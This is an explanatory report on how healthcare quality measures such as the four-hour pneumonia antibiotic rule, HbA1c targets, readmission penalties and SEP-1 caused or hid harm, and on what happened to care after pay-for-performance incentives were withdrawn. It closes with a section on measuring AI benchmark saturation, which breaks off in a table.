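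Neither study had a comparison group, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the result. However, in a federal survey of 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms from 2001 to 2005, doctors diagnosed pneumonia in roughly one visit in ten both before and after public reporting began, and there was little sign of a general rise in unnecessary antibiotics. Differences between hospitals' scores mostly reflected how long patients waited to see a doctor, so the measure was partly a gauge of crowding. But the survey didn't check diagnoses against X-rays, and it ended soon after reporting started. The evidence suggests that the rule led to misdiagnosis in at least some hospitals, but nobody knows how many.

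*Public Reporting of Antibiotic Timing in Patients with Pneumonia* (Wachter, Flanders and colleagues, 2008) examines what went wrong with the antibiotic-timing rule. In a summary from the Society of Hospital Medicine, *Door to Antibiotics Time in Pneumonia* (2008), Robert Wachter calls the rule "the first truly dangerous measure in the era of public quality reporting" and says that studies had documented thousands of patients receiving antibiotics for other illnesses. The two before-and-after studies together covered just over a thousand patients, so his figure must come from other work or from extrapolation.

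The explanation of what went wrong is more convincing. CMS introduced the measure without field-testing it or consulting the emergency doctors who would have to follow it. Many of the people who proposed and endorsed it had done the studies it was based on. Wachter, who knew some of the committee and thought them competent, suggested in reply to a reader that lung and infection specialists saw a different set of pneumonia patients. Other doctors call them in once the pneumonia is obvious, often for patients who have deteriorated after late treatment. Wachter and colleagues recommended involving front-line doctors, setting a target range such as 80% to 100% where a perfect score is not sensible, and building in a way to reassess each measure.

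By March 2008, Today's Hospitalist (2008) was reporting signs that the criticism would change the measure, and by July the limit had risen from four hours to six. CMS adopted the six-hour version, PN-5c, in the rule it issued that August. Wachter welcomed the change as less harmful but noted that six hours had no better evidence behind it than four. The change also left the counting rule as it was, so the measure still gave doctors no credit for withholding antibiotics from patients who did not need them.

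The case for any fixed limit kept weakening. Yu and Wyer (2008), in *Evidence behind the 4-hour rule for initiation of antibiotic therapy*, reviewed the observational studies and concluded that they did not support an inflexible deadline for stable patients. Pines (2009), in *Time to Antibiotics*, a position statement for the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, called the validity of the supporting data inconsistent. Quattromani, Powell and colleagues (2011) found no association between hospitals' scores on the measure and inpatient deaths. CMS removed PN-5c in its fiscal 2012 rule, published in August 2011.

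### Blood sugar below 7%

HbA1c is the percentage of haemoglobin that has glucose attached, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. The evidence for lowering it came from randomised trials, so it was much stronger than the evidence for the pneumonia rule. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study (1998) followed 3,867 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes for about ten years. Median HbA1c was 7.0% in the intensive treatment group and 7.9% in the comparison group. The intensive group also had a 25% lower risk of damage to small blood vessels, such as those in the eyes. The trial did not show a significant reduction in deaths.

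American guidelines recommended an HbA1c level below 7% for most adults with diabetes. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which maintains the measures that US health plans report, had previously counted only patients with very poor control, above 9%. It added the share of patients below 7% to its 2007 measure set.

A pass/fail threshold of 7% for hemoglobin A1c rewards the wrong effort. Lowering a patient's level from 11% to 8% helps the patient a great deal but doesn't change the score. Lowering it from 7.2% to 6.9% brings little benefit but counts as a success, even if the patient is 78 and needs insulin to get there. Insulin and some other diabetes drugs can push blood sugar dangerously low, causing falls, confusion or loss of consciousness. Pogach, Engelgau and Aron (2007) criticised the threshold in *Measuring Progress Toward Achieving Hemoglobin A1c Goals in Diabetes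 Care* soon after NCQA adopted it, and argued for partial credit.

The decisive evidence came from the ACCORD trial in February 2008. Researchers had randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and either heart disease or a high risk of it to one of two targets for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar. The intensive group's target was below 6%, and the other group's was between 7% and 7.9%. Participants were 62 years old on average. After an average of three and a half years, 257 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the other, or about one extra death for every 95 people treated intensively. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

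ACCORD's intensive target was a full percentage point below NCQA's 7%, and patients in that group reached a median of 6.4%, so the trial did not test NCQA's measure. ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 people published at the same time, lowered HbA1c to about 6.5% with gentler treatment and no excess deaths. Nobody has therefore shown that the 7% measure killed patients. But ACCORD refuted the assumption that lower was always safer, and without that assumption there was no good reason to reward doctors for pushing older people with heart disease below a fixed threshold.

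In response, NCQA held back public reporting of the measure. In its 2009 measure set, it limited the below-7% target to adults under 65 without heart disease or other serious complications, and added a below-8% measure for the wider population. The correction took about a year from the trial's announcement.

Treatment changed far more slowly than the measure. Lipska, Ross and colleagues (2015), in *Potential Overtreatment of Diabetes Mellitus in Older Adults With Tight Glycemic Control*, used national survey data on 1,288 people over 65 with diabetes. From 2001 to 2010, about 62% had an HbA1c below 7%, and more than half of those were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, another drug that can cause dangerously low blood sugar. The proportion below 7% was about the same among very sick and healthy patients, and it did not fall over the decade. The data end a year or two after NCQA's revision,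 so they can't show its full effect.

### Penalties for readmission

When a patient returns to hospital two weeks after discharge, the cause may be a premature discharge, a mix-up over medicines or the lack of a follow-up appointment. *Rehospitalizations among Patients in the Medicare Fee-for-Service Program* (Jencks, Williams and Coleman, 2009) found that about a fifth of Medicare patients discharged from hospital returned within 30 days, and estimated that unplanned returns had cost Medicare $17.4 billion in 2004. Better discharge planning had reduced readmissions in trials, which was some evidence that hospitals could prevent them, but no trial had tested penalising hospitals that didn't.

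Congress created the hospital readmission penalties in the health reform law of March 2010. They began in October 2012 for patients treated for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, a patient's return to any acute care hospital within 30 days counts against the hospital that discharged them. The penalty can now reach 3% of a hospital's basic Medicare payments.

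A hospital can lower its readmission rate by looking after patients better, but also by turning them away from the emergency department or keeping them under observation without formally admitting them. A patient who dies at home 12 days after discharge has not been readmitted, so the death counts the same as a recovery. In a 2010 letter, *Are All Readmissions Bad Readmissions?*, Gorodeski, Starling and Blackstone raised a version of this concern, reporting that hospitals with higher readmission rates for heart failure tended to have lower death rates. A comparison between hospitals can't show that readmission saves lives, but it was a reason to monitor mortality from the start.

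Seven years passed before a large study found a problem with the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Implementation With Readmission and Mortality Outcomes in Heart Failure*, used a clinical registry to follow 115,245 Medicare patients with heart failure at 416 hospitals. After adjustment for patients' condition, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the programme to 18.4% once penalties were in force. Over the same period, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year rose from 31.3% to 36.3%.

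Those headline figures compare averages before and after, so they would include any rise that was already under way. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2018) tried to allow for that in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. They divided about eight million hospital stays from 2005 to 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the law and two after it, and asked whether deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster than they had before.

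| Change in deaths within 30 days of discharge (percentage points) | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two periods before the law | +0.27 | +0.04 |
| After the law passed | +0.49 | +0.26 |
| After penalties began | +0.52 | +0.44 |

There was no such increase for heart attacks. For the other two conditions, the increase was mainly among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were keeping sick people out.

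Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues used much the same Medicare data in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (2018) and reached the opposite conclusion. They plotted monthly deaths from 2006 to 2014 and checked whether the trend changed when the law passed or when the penalties began, a method known as interrupted time series. Deaths after discharge for heart failure rose from 7.4% to 9.2%, but the rise had begun before the law, and the trend did not change at either date.

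Both results can come from the same data. Suppose mortality is flat until January 2009, then climbs by 0.02 points a month for reasons unrelated to the law. The average rises by about 0.08 points between the two periods before the law, by 0.53 between the second of those and the first period after it, and by 0.60 between the two periods after it. Wadhera's method would show a large acceleration after the law. Khera's would correctly show no change in trend in 2010. But if hospitals had changed their habits gradually over several years, the trend would not bend sharply, and Khera's method could miss a real effect.

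The result also depends on whether deaths are counted from discharge or from admission. Khera and colleagues found that deaths in hospital fell over the same years, from 4.3% to 3.5% for heart failure. If hospitals send more dying patients home or to a hospice, deaths after discharge rise even if no additional patients die. I think the most important finding in the dispute comes from Wadhera and colleagues, who were on the side that raised the alarm. When they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead, they found no significant increase beyond the earlier trend for any of the three conditions.

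Neither camp was entirely impartial. Several of Khera's co-authors, for example, worked at the Yale centre that develops readmission measures for CMS. The penalties may have increased deaths among heart failure patients, but the studies so far do not establish that they did. A trial that could settle the question is no longer possible now that the penalties apply nationwide.

CMS has never withdrawn the readmission penalties on grounds of mortality. Congress changed them in 2016 to address a different complaint, that they fell hardest on hospitals with many poor patients. CMS has calculated the penalties from two years of data since fiscal 2027, according to the regulation's text on eCFR. Readmissions after sepsis will also count towards the penalties from fiscal 2030, after hospitals have received their results privately for two years, according to CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective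 Payment System* (2026).

### The sepsis bundle

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it contributes to more than 350,000 deaths a year in the United States. CMS's measure of sepsis care, SEP-1, grew out of a 2001 trial at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Emanuel Rivers and colleagues reported that a strict protocol for the first six hours of care had cut the hospital death rate by 16 percentage points. Three much larger trials, ProCESS, ARISE and ProMISe, later found no advantage over usual care (Ramzy 2026, *Effect of Sepsis Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance and Implementation on Mortality*). All three had reported their results by March 2015, and CMS started collecting SEP-1 data that October.

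SEP-1 differs from the original protocol, so the trials did not refute it directly. Within three hours, clinicians must test the blood for lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), take blood cultures, give antibiotics and, for patients with low blood pressure or very high lactate, give 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight. That is more than two litres for someone weighing 70 kilograms, which can be risky for a patient with heart failure. Further steps follow within six hours.

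Under SEP-1, a hospital gets credit for a patient only if it completes every required step. If it completed each of five steps for 95% of patients, and misses were independent, it would pass for only about 77% of them. A doctor who deliberately gives less fluid to a patient with a weak heart fails in the same way as one who forgets the antibiotics. SEP-1 also has the same gap as the pneumonia rule. Hospitals pick cases for review from patients with a sepsis code on their record, so the score normally leaves out anyone who received strong antibiotics for suspected sepsis but turned out to have something else.

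Michael Klompas and Chanu Rhee objected to SEP-1 within a year of its launch, in *The CMS Sepsis Mandate: Right Disease, Wrong Measure* (2016). The Infectious Diseases Society of America asked for changes in 2020, citing overdiagnosis and antibiotic resistance. In October 2023, two months after CMS announced that SEP-1 would affect payments, the society and five other professional organisations called for the measure's retirement. Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023) reports that they wanted measures of patients' outcomes instead.

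*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 studies of whether SEP-1 reduces deaths. All were observational, and the reviewers rated none at low risk of bias. Twelve compared patients who did and did not get the full bundle; five of these found a benefit for at least some patients and seven found none. The other five compared deaths before and after hospitals introduced SEP-1. Only one of these found an improvement, and it did not adjust for the existing trend.

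The best evidence for SEP-1 is a study by Townsend and colleagues of 245,740 Medicare patients. After matching similar patients, they estimated that full compliance was associated with a death rate 5.7 percentage points lower. If compliance caused that difference, two of the before-and-after studies should have detected some of it. Barbash and colleagues, with 51,810 patients at 11 hospitals, estimated a change of 0.1 points, with a margin of about one point either way. Rhee and colleagues found no change among 117,510 patients at 114 hospitals. Compliance at those hospitals did not rise from zero to 100%, so the expected effect would be smaller than 5.7 points, but it's hard to see why there would be none.

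The studies that found a benefit also differ on which patients benefited. Sloan and colleagues saw it only in patients with septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, in which blood pressure collapses, while Bauer and colleagues saw it only in patients without shock.

Confounding could produce this pattern, and Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, set out to measure it. Clinicians read the full records of 590 patients at four teaching hospitals, looking for complications that billing data miss, such as confusion on arrival or an urgent procedure at the bedside. Patients whose care failed SEP-1 were more likely to have these problems. The researchers then added patients' characteristics to the analysis step by step:

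| Adjusted for | Odds of death with full compliance, relative to without |
|---|---|
| No patient characteristics | 0.60 |
| Age, other demographics and existing illnesses | 0.71 |
| Also the source of infection | 0.71 |
| Also severity of illness | 0.86 |
| Also complexity on arrival | 1.08 |

A ratio below 1 means fewer deaths with compliance, so the apparent benefit disappears in the final estimate. With only 81 deaths, however, that estimate is very uncertain (0.61 to 1.91) and is compatible with either substantial benefit or substantial harm. The study is stronger evidence that the favourable results are untrustworthy than that SEP-1 has no effect. It also matters for overtreatment, because 155 of the 590 patients, all of whom had a sepsis code, turned out to be ill mainly from something other than a bacterial infection.

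Sepsis Alliance (2025), a patient organisation, wants CMS to keep SEP-1 alongside new outcome measures, arguing that results depend on the first few hours of care and that no other national measure covers them. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) partly supports this argument. It studied 49,331 patients in New York State, which has a similar mandate. Each hour's delay in giving antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of death, but delay in completing the fluids made no clear difference. This is a reason to encourage prompt antibiotics in sepsis, but only a weak reason to score the whole bundle as a single pass or fail.

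Direct evidence that SEP-1 has injured patients is also weaker than the evidence against the pneumonia rule. Critics mainly complain of unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, extra work, and a lack of benefit.

Meanwhile, SEP-1 has become more firmly established. CMS's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) introduced hospitals to version 5.18a of the specifications in May 2026, and CMS's summary of its July 2026 rule mentions no change to the measure. Quality Reporting Center's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) lists SEP-1 as one of six safety measures that together make up a quarter of a hospital's score for payments from October 2026 to September 2027. A hospital starts earning achievement points at 61.8% compliance and gets full marks at 86.1%, so the measure is far from topped out.

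### Which warnings came first

In all four cases, clinicians objected first, usually with arguments about incentives rather than reports of injured patients. Studies of patient records followed one to seven years later. The randomised trial ACCORD prompted by far the fastest response, but its researchers had designed it to answer a medical question, and it was relevant to a quality measure only by luck.

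Scheduled reviews did not start any of these corrections. SEP-1 had the most reviews, and *NQF Releases Statement Detailing Appeals Board Decision on SEP-1 Endorsement Status* (National Quality Forum, 2022) gives their history. The forum, which then endorsed measures for CMS, first endorsed SEP-1 in 2008 and kept the endorsement through three scheduled reviews and two early ones. Six organisations appealed in January 2022. The appeals board could consider only whether there was a procedural error or new evidence likely to change the decision. It found neither, voting 5–0 on each question, and so never debated whether SEP-1 saves lives.

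Harm from a measure is hard to find partly because the measure's own data tend to leave it out. Patients with heart failure who got needless antibiotics were missing from the pneumonia score. Diabetic patients who collapsed from low blood sugar counted as well controlled, and patients who died at home counted as not readmitted. A reviewer could study these scores for years and see only improvement. Finding the harm required data on the final diagnoses of everyone treated, admissions for low blood sugar, or deaths.

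The table counts the delay from the first published warning described above. Earlier complaints may exist, so the true delays could be longer.

| Measure | In use from | First warning | Main evidence of harm | Response | Delay after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia antibiotics within four hours | 2004 | 2006 | Hospital record studies, 2007 and 2008 | Six-hour limit in 2008; removed in August 2011 rule | 2 years to revision, 5 to removal |
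| HbA1c below 7% | 2007 measure set | 2007 | ACCORD trial, February 2008 (indirect) | Restricted to younger, healthier patients in 2009 set | About 2 years; 1 year after the trial |
| Readmission penalties | October 2012 | 2010, before launch | Registry and Medicare data, 2017–2018 (disputed) | No change on grounds of mortality; sepsis to be added | 16 years, still in use |
| SEP-1 | October 2015 | 2016 | Concerns about overtreatment; no clear mortality benefit | Revised repeatedly; now affects payment | 10 years, still in use |

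## What happens to care after a measure is withdrawn?

Removing a good measure can harm patients. If doctors check diabetic patients' feet mainly because they are paid to, they may stop when the payments end. Most of the evidence comes from general practice in the United Kingdom, where governments paid heavily for high scores and then ended the payments at different times in different places.

### Starting and stopping payment in British general practice

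The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) began in April 2004. It paid general practices, which are typically small businesses owned by their doctors, for their scores on more than 150 quality indicators. The payments made up 20–25% of a practice's income. Officials dropped many of the indicators at the end of March 2014. Two years later, Scotland ended QOF payments altogether, while England kept them.

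In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme and calculated effects from 11 of them. Like Khera and colleagues in the readmissions dispute, they used interrupted time series, here to estimate how far later scores departed from the earlier trend. For example, if the share of diabetic patients who get a foot check rose from 60% to 63% to 66% in the three years before payment began, the trend would put it at 69% after one year of payment and 75% after three. If the share instead jumped to 76% in the first year and stayed there, the estimated effect of payment would be seven percentage points at one year but only one point at three.

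One year after payment began, the median indicator was 6.1 points above its earlier trend, but after three years the gap was only 0.7 points. Withdrawal had a larger and more lasting effect. Across 31 indicators, recorded performance was a median of 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 points after three.

The two sets of results cover different indicators, so it doesn't follow that paying and then stopping left care 12 points worse than never paying at all. For 14 groups of similar indicators with data on both changes, the median gain at three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9. The gains are also harder to estimate than the losses, because scores were already rising before 2004 and nobody knows whether they would have kept rising at the same speed. Before the withdrawals, scores were fairly stable.

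The type of care made a large difference:

| Type of indicator | Example | Three years after payment began (points from trend) | Three years after payment ended (points from trend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process | Recording blood pressure | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex process | Eye screening in diabetes | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | Blood pressure under control | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | Flu vaccination | +3.2 | −2.8 |

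Each figure in the last column is a median of only six to eleven indicators. Doctors did not routinely record some of the complex processes, such as pre-pregnancy advice for women with epilepsy, until QOF paid them to. A large fall may mean only that they stopped recording them.

### High scores did not predict a safe withdrawal

A high score is a poor basis for predicting what will happen to care when payment for a measure ends, because it is equally compatible with a secure habit and with one that depends on the payment. Payers often drop a measure because nearly everyone scores well on it, which is the reasoning behind CMS's topped-out test, and they may assume that good care has become a habit. Ho and colleagues found no sign that indicators with higher scores held up better after withdrawal. The correlation between an indicator's score before withdrawal and its change three years later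 was only 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, though with 31 indicators they could have missed a moderate relationship.

Among Scottish patients with coronary heart disease, the share with a record of taking aspirin or a similar drug fell slightly, from 91.7% in 2013–14 to 90.1% in 2018–19, nearly three years after payments for both measures ended. The share whose last blood pressure reading was at or below 150/90 fell much more, from 87.6% to 75.9%.

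These figures come from *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023), which compared 16 indicators in Scotland with the same indicators in England, where payments continued. The comparison was possible because Scotland kept collecting data for three years after it abolished QOF. Scotland ended all the payments at once, so officials had not chosen indicators they thought they could safely drop.

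After three years, ten of the 16 indicators were significantly lower than expected from earlier trends and the English results. The shortfall was 40.2 points for mental health care plans and 22.8 for diabetic foot screening. It ranged from 10.4 to 18.5 points for the six blood pressure indicators and from 2.1 to 5.0 for the three blood sugar indicators. None of the five treatment indicators differed significantly from expected levels.

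The comparison with England matters because care can decline for reasons other than withdrawal. Flu vaccination among Scottish patients with diabetes fell from 78.2% to 69.0% over the period, but it had already been falling before the payments ended. After allowing for that trend and for changes in England, the estimated effect of withdrawal was 2.4 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

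### Worse care or worse recording?

The main objection to all these studies is that doctors may have continued to provide the care and simply stopped recording it in the form QOF required. Morales and colleagues think this explains much of the Scottish decline. The largest falls were in the indicators that depended most on how doctors kept their records. British practices issue almost all prescriptions electronically, and the results of laboratory tests they request enter the patient's record automatically. But doctors can either enter a blood pressure reading in a coded field, which counts towards the indicator, or type it in their notes, which doesn't. For a care plan, they tick a box to confirm that it exists.

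QOF also counts a missing result as a failure. Suppose a practice measures the blood pressure of 100 patients, and 85 have it under control. After payments end, the doctors type the readings for 15 patients into their notes instead of the coded field. If about 13 of those patients have their blood pressure under control, the practice's score falls from 85% to 72%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed. The estimated Scottish decline for people with high blood pressure was similar, at 13.7 points.

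The scores may also have overstated the quality of care while the payments lasted. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were systematically lower than those taken at other times of year, and tended to cluster at the payment target. Part of the later fall could therefore be due to more accurate recording.

Changes in recording cannot explain the whole decline, however. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) compared 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 with six that kept them, across 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. All 12 fell in the first year, while the other six barely changed. Records of lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points, which may mostly be a change in recording. But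 thyroid testing in patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 percentage points, and since those results reach the record automatically, practices must have been doing fewer tests.

| What the indicator counts | How it reaches the record | What a fall could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Automatically | Less treatment |
| Laboratory test | Automatically | Fewer tests |
| Laboratory result within target | Automatically, but a missing test counts as a failure | Fewer tests or worse control |
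| Blood pressure within target | In a coded field or in free text | Worse control, fewer readings, or readings outside the coded field |
| Advice or a care plan | Tick box or code | Less care or less recording, with no way to tell which |

The results varied with the patients, even among laboratory tests. Three years after withdrawal in England, testing for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was down by 37.5% among people with serious mental illness, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In Scotland, the indicators for HbA1c control in people with diabetes fell by at most five points. Doctors need the test to manage diabetes, with or without payment, but for a patient with schizophrenia it is a precaution that is easier to skip. In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) found immediate changes in cholesterol and other checks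 for people with serious mental illness when payments stopped, and again when they resumed under QOF. They also note that general practitioners monitor patients with conditions such as diabetes more closely anyway.

A score can also change because a practice excuses more patients from the calculation. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, studied Tower Hamlets in east London, where 29 of 36 practices left QOF for a local scheme without losing income. The practices that left scored 80% on reviews of recently diagnosed cancer patients, while those that stayed scored 97%. When the researchers included excused patients, the scores were 63% and 62% respectively. Most of the apparent advantage of staying in QOF came from excusing patients, although the data don't show whether there were good clinical reasons for it. Morales and colleagues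 avoided this problem by counting excused patients.

Evaluators can check an unreliable indicator against other data. For blood pressure, Morales and colleagues suggest looking at prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and at hospital admissions for heart attacks. If readings appear to worsen while prescriptions and admissions stay the same, poorer recording is the more likely explanation.

### Why some hospitals kept performing well

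Screening rates fell at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, after it dropped two financial incentives. *The impact of removing financial incentives from clinical quality indicators* (Lester, Schmittdiel and colleagues, 2010) followed 35 of its facilities in northern California. Screening of diabetic patients for eye disease rose from 84.9% to 88.1% while the incentive was in place, then fell to 80.5% in the four years after it was removed. Cervical cancer screening fell from 78.0% to 74.3% over five years without an incentive, then began to rise when Kaiser restored the incentive. The figures came from laboratory data and records of visits to eye clinics, so the declines can't be explained by doctors recording fewer of the screenings they did.

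Performance held at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) after it stopped paying bonuses tied to quality measures. *Sustainability of Quality Improvement Following Removal of Pay-for-Performance Incentives* (Benzer, Young and colleagues, 2014) covers seven measures of heart and pneumonia care at 128 VA hospitals. Six improved significantly while the VA paid bonuses for them. After the bonuses ended, average scores changed by between −2 and +4 points, and none of the changes was clearly different from zero. Independent reviewers had checked randomly selected patient records, which makes manipulation less likely. *Discontinuation of performance-based financing in primary health care* (El-Shal, Cubi-Molla and Jofre-Bonet, 2022) summarises work by Hysong and colleagues, who also found no deterioration in VA outpatient care after measures lost their incentives.

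One possible explanation is that the VA kept measuring performance and reporting it to its hospitals for at least a year after it stopped paying. Similarly, when CMS dropped measures from the star ratings of private Medicare insurance plans, it kept monitoring those measures and publishing the scores on its website, according to Reid, Kommareddi and colleagues (2021), in *Does Removing Financial Incentives Lead to Declines in Performance?* Morales and colleagues list that study among those that found no decline.

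But reporting cannot be the whole explanation. Kaiser's cervical screening rates fell even though it continued to report them to its facilities. In Tower Hamlets, local officials kept tracking some indicators they no longer paid for, and scores fell on five of the six examined. Scores also fell on all five indicators that the new scheme still paid for, perhaps because changing schemes disrupted the practices' administration.

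Care may hold up better after an incentive ends if it is supported by systems built into everyday work. When Kaiser ended its incentive for eye screening, it also stopped sending facilities lists of patients who were due, but clinicians still received a printed prompt about overdue cervical smears at each visit. Eye screening fell by about 1.9 percentage points a year and cervical screening by about 0.7. Benzer and colleagues suggest that the VA's bonuses may have had lasting effects because they went to facilities and their managers, who could reorganise the work so that good care didn't depend on extra effort from each doctor. This is plausible, but neither study had a comparison group, and they covered different kinds of care.

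Some withdrawals are also less complete than they look. One early study found that performance held after QOF stopped paying for eight indicators, but Morales and colleagues point out that related payments remained for seven of them. For example, QOF stopped paying practices to measure heart patients' blood pressure but still paid them for controlling it, which they couldn't demonstrate without measuring it.

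*The impact of removing financial incentives and/or audit and feedback* (Hocking, Wood and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that separated the effects of payment and feedback. The Australian clinics in the trial had been receiving both for testing young adults for chlamydia. They were paid 5 to 8 Australian dollars per test, and every quarter a researcher delivered a report on each doctor's testing rate and suggested ways to improve it. The researchers randomly assigned clinics to lose the payment, the feedback, both or neither, and 55 clinics provided data.

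Withdrawing the payment reduced testing by an estimated 0.9 points compared with keeping it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Withdrawing the feedback reduced testing by 2.6 points, and the margin of error only just excluded zero. Feedback therefore seems to have mattered, but the trial is not firm evidence that it mattered more than payment, and the payments were tiny compared with QOF's. The feedback also included practical help, so its effect was not due to monitoring alone.

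Testing fell even in the clinics that kept both. In the clinics that lost the payment, the rate dropped from 20.2% to 11.7%, and anyone comparing only the rates before and after would have attributed the whole drop to the withdrawal. In the interview *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, one of Minchin's co-authors suggests that payers running large schemes could choose at random which practices lose their incentives first. Lester and colleagues recommend reducing payments in steps and deciding in advance how large a decline should trigger a review.

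Stable performance after a measure is withdrawn can be bad for patients if the measure was harmful. One of the seven VA measures was the share of pneumonia patients who received antibiotics within four hours, the same limit that had encouraged misdiagnosis elsewhere. That share rose from 64% to 82% while the VA paid bonuses for it, and from 81% to 85% in the two years after payment stopped, so the behaviour evidently continued without the bonus. A payer that withdraws a measure because it is dangerous may also have to stop reporting the scores, remove the reminders and explain the decision to clinicians.

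### Effects on care that nobody paid for

Patients are not necessarily worse off overall when a withdrawn indicator falls. Scotland abolished QOF partly to give doctors more time for patients, but Morales and colleagues had no data on care outside the scheme. Some evidence suggests that QOF had drawn attention away from such care. Ho and colleagues report that three years after QOF began, 19 indicators that never carried a payment were a median of 1.9 points below their earlier trend. They also cite a comparison with other countries in which deaths from the conditions QOF covered fell no faster than expected, so a loss of several points on its indicators may cause fewer deaths than it seems to.

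Evidence from Egypt points the other way. El-Shal and colleagues studied the end of performance bonuses in 2008 using household surveys, which don't depend on clinics' records. They found no significant change in the outcomes that the bonuses had directly targeted. But among outcomes the bonuses had not directly targeted, the share of women who received iron supplements in pregnancy fell by 9.4 points, and deaths among children under five rose by 2.7 points, or 27 extra deaths per thousand children. A rise that large is hard to attribute to the change in bonuses alone. The only survey after the change took place in 2014, and by then the government had begun paying clinics according to their number of outpatient visits.

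## How can evaluators tell that a benchmark no longer separates models?

CMS has a formula for deciding when hospitals score so uniformly well on a measure that it no longer separates them. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent, and some use a fixed threshold. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80%, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but high scores don't show that models perform equally well. If two models score 91% and 97% on 10,000 questions, both pass either threshold, but the second makes a third as many mistakes.

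Evaluators can learn more by comparing the differences between models' scores with the noise in those scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. It also distinguishes saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones, on which the best models are statistically tied but still well below the ceiling.

The distinction matters because a stagnant benchmark may recover, so retiring it while models are tied could discard a useful test. The models may all lack some ability that the next generation will have, and scores will then spread out again. In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a benchmark that recovered.

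### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn the idea into a number between 0 and 1. They take the scores of the five best models, written as fractions from s<sub>1</sub> (the best) to s<sub>5</sub>, and the number of questions, n:

- Standard error of a score: SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / n<sub>eff</sub>), where n<sub>eff</sub> = n<sup>0.5</sup>
- Standard error of the difference: SE<sub>Δ</sub> = √(SE(s<sub>1</sub>)² + SE(s<sub>5</sub>)²)
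- Gap relative to noise: R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE<sub>Δ</sub>
- Saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The standard error estimates how much a score would typically change if the benchmark contained a different set of equally good questions. R is the gap between the scores of the first and fifth models, measured in standard errors. If the scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index falls towards 0. The study calls an index of at least 0.9 very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

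Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so SE<sub>Δ</sub> = √((0.0475 + 0.0651) / 22.4), or about 7.1 percentage points. R is 2 / 7.1, or about 0.28, and the index is about 0.92, which is very high.

Taking the square root greatly changes the index, because it treats a test of 500 questions as if it had 22. With the full 500, SE<sub>Δ</sub> is 1.5 points, R is 1.33 and the index is about 0.17, which is low. But the two models are still statistically tied, because a gap is significant at the 95% level only if R exceeds 1.96, and at that value the index is only 0.02. A low index can therefore describe models whose scores are not significantly different.

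Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to dominate the results. But a larger test does measure more precisely. Some discount is reasonable, since questions on the same subject tend to overlap in what they test, but the square root cuts 500 questions to about 22, which is severe.

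Recalculating the index with the full number of questions left only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) in the same band. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but a poor one to whether either has passed a given saturation threshold.

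The study gives detailed figures for five benchmarks. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the full number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index in the study | Index with full question count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
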